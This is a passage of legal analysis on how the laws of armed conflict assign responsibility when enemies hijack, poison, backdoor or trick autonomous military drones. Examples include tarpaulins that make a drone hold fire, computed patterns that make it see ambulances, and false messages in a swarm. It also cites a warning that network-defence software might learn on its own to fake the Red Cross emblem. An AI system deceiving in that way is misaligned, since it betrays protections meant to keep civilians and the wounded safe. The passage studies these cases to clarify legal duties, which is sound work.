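The least disputed case is the one in which the enemy takes over the drone completely. If he uses it to kill the other side's people, he is the attacker and owes all the duties in Article 57, even if he is trying to save his own civilians. In one of the Toolkit's examples, a state sends an incoming missile back into a neighbourhood in the country that launched it, which is an unlawful attack on civilians. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (Van Benthem, 2021) also treats sending a missile back as an attack. Article 58 seems to conflict with this because it requires defenders to protect their own people,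 but it requires only what is feasible, and the Toolkit reads "feasible" as excluding any measure that would break another rule.

Sometimes neither side clearly controls a weapon. If both sides struggle for control of a missile and it crashes into houses, the Oslo Manual's experts thought it might be impossible to hold either responsible. The Toolkit, however, would give the hacking side at least some of the responsibility if that side could predict that its own civilians would be in greater danger.

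Before the intrusion, the owner arguably has to take feasible steps to keep hackers out. Once he has lost control of the drone, he can't cancel its attack, but he can try to regain control, and the duty of constant care would seem to require him to ground the rest of the fleet until he knows how the intruder got in. Article 37 would be relevant if the intruder used the drone to feign protection, such as by broadcasting the signals of an air ambulance before an attack.

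### Tricks that make the drone hold its fire

After the army has retrained the drone to ignore covered trucks, the enemy may put tarpaulins on his troop carriers. This is ordinary camouflage if he only wants them to reach the front unseen. But soldiers who pose as civilians to get close to their opponents and kill them commit perfidy under Article 37, which forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by inviting him to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust.

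A computed pattern might make the drone classify a vehicle as an ambulance when a person would recognize it as a troop carrier. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read Article 37 as protecting only human trust, arguing that a machine that follows its programming can't be fooled. On this reading, the pattern is perfidious only if it also deceives a person, such as an operator.

Two years later he took a different view with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei in Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which imagines a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits medical codes. The defenders' software holds fire, as the law requires for a real medical convoy, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. They argue that what matters is whether the false signal induced the machine to obey the law. Otherwise, weapons that respected ambulances more faithfully would be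 easier to exploit, and armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore ambulances. This is the stronger reading, since the rule exists so that armies can safely respect protective signs.

They limit their argument to deception that humans intend. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) describes a warning from Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that software defending a network might learn by itself to fake the Red Cross emblem, which would make intent much harder to find.

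The enemy could also make the drone falsely detect a crowd of civilians around a troop carrier, so that it breaks off its attack. Kwik is inclined not to call this human shielding, because no civilian is in danger.

### The second farm truck

According to Kwik, the owner must guard only against tricks he can foresee and identify. An army that tested its drone sensibly but missed the effect of a tarpaulin may therefore have a good defence when the drone hits the first covered truck. That defence weakens once someone inspects the wreck. Each launch is a new decision under Article 57, and even if the drone and its software are unchanged, the officer now knows that it will hit covered trucks.

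If the officer takes no new precautions, he risks launching an indiscriminate attack. Kwik says the same of an owner who releases a badly poisoned system, and Nijs makes a similar argument about known jamming. The officer can't excuse himself by saying that the enemy handed out the tarpaulins. Kwik compares him to an attacker facing human shields, who can't pass responsibility for excessive casualties to the side that placed the shields.

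The enemy can also learn from the wreck. He may have covered a few trucks for innocent reasons, but if he sees which ones burn and then hands out more tarpaulins, he can foresee the deaths. The same evidence can therefore add to the duties of both sides. Kwik's description of responsibility as "transferring" from one party to the other can obscure this, although he insists that the owner keeps his duty to monitor the weapon.

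Nijs holds the owner to what he "reasonably should have known", so an army could still be responsible if it stayed ignorant by not inspecting wrecks. Kwik also wants owners to keep records of what their weapons did, because the owner is probably the only one who can find out which trick misled the weapons. Those records could help to convict the enemy, but they would also show when the owner learned of the weakness.

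### Careless owners and ruthless enemies

Holding only the enemy responsible may reward an army for fielding weapons carelessly. Suppose a six-week search by a red team would cost the army $500,000 and uncover the tarpaulin problem. If only the enemy answers for the harm to the farmers, the search brings the army no legal benefit, and the less the army has searched, the more easily it can claim that the trick was unforeseeable. The army is also the only party that can retrain the drone, add an operator or choose another road.

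Blaming a weapon's owner may reward an enemy who puts civilians in danger. Kwik points out that a few shocking deaths could turn local people against an army and force it to retire weapons that otherwise work well. If only the owner were legally responsible, an enemy who spent $5,000 on tarpaulins would gain a legal as well as a military advantage from the farmers' deaths.

These objections are strongest against a rule that makes one side answer for everything. Both sides can break the law over the same truck, and Article 51(8) makes it difficult to read the Protocol in any other way. There is still a choice to make when the enemy knows about a trick that the owner couldn't have discovered, and in that case it is fair to put the main responsibility on the enemy. But Kwik's reason for doing so is that many patterns are invisible to people, whereas any operator can see a tarpaulin and any tester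 can buy one. The owner's excuse is therefore weaker for crude tricks than for computed patterns.

Boothby concedes that it can also be hard to prove what the enemy intended. Kwik suggests inferring intent from how the trick works. A backdoor gives its author such exact control that he almost certainly wanted the result. A tarpaulin is much weaker evidence, because farmers use them anyway and the enemy can say he was keeping the grain dry. Kwik accepts that evidence will often be missing, and says his test mainly helps parties who act in good faith and want to know their duties. An enemy who hands out tarpaulins to get farmers killed is not acting in good faith, so an owner would be foolish to test less in the hope that this enemy will take precautions.

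The foreseeability test gives no clear answer when neither side can predict what will happen. Kwik's example is a drone swarm that shares information without a central controller. The enemy slips in a drone that sends false messages, and he can't predict how the effects will spread any better than the owner can. Foreseeability is then no reason to treat the enemy as the attacker. But the owner chose to launch a swarm whose reactions he couldn't anticipate, and the ICRC already considers such swarms likely to be unlawful when they rely on machine learning.
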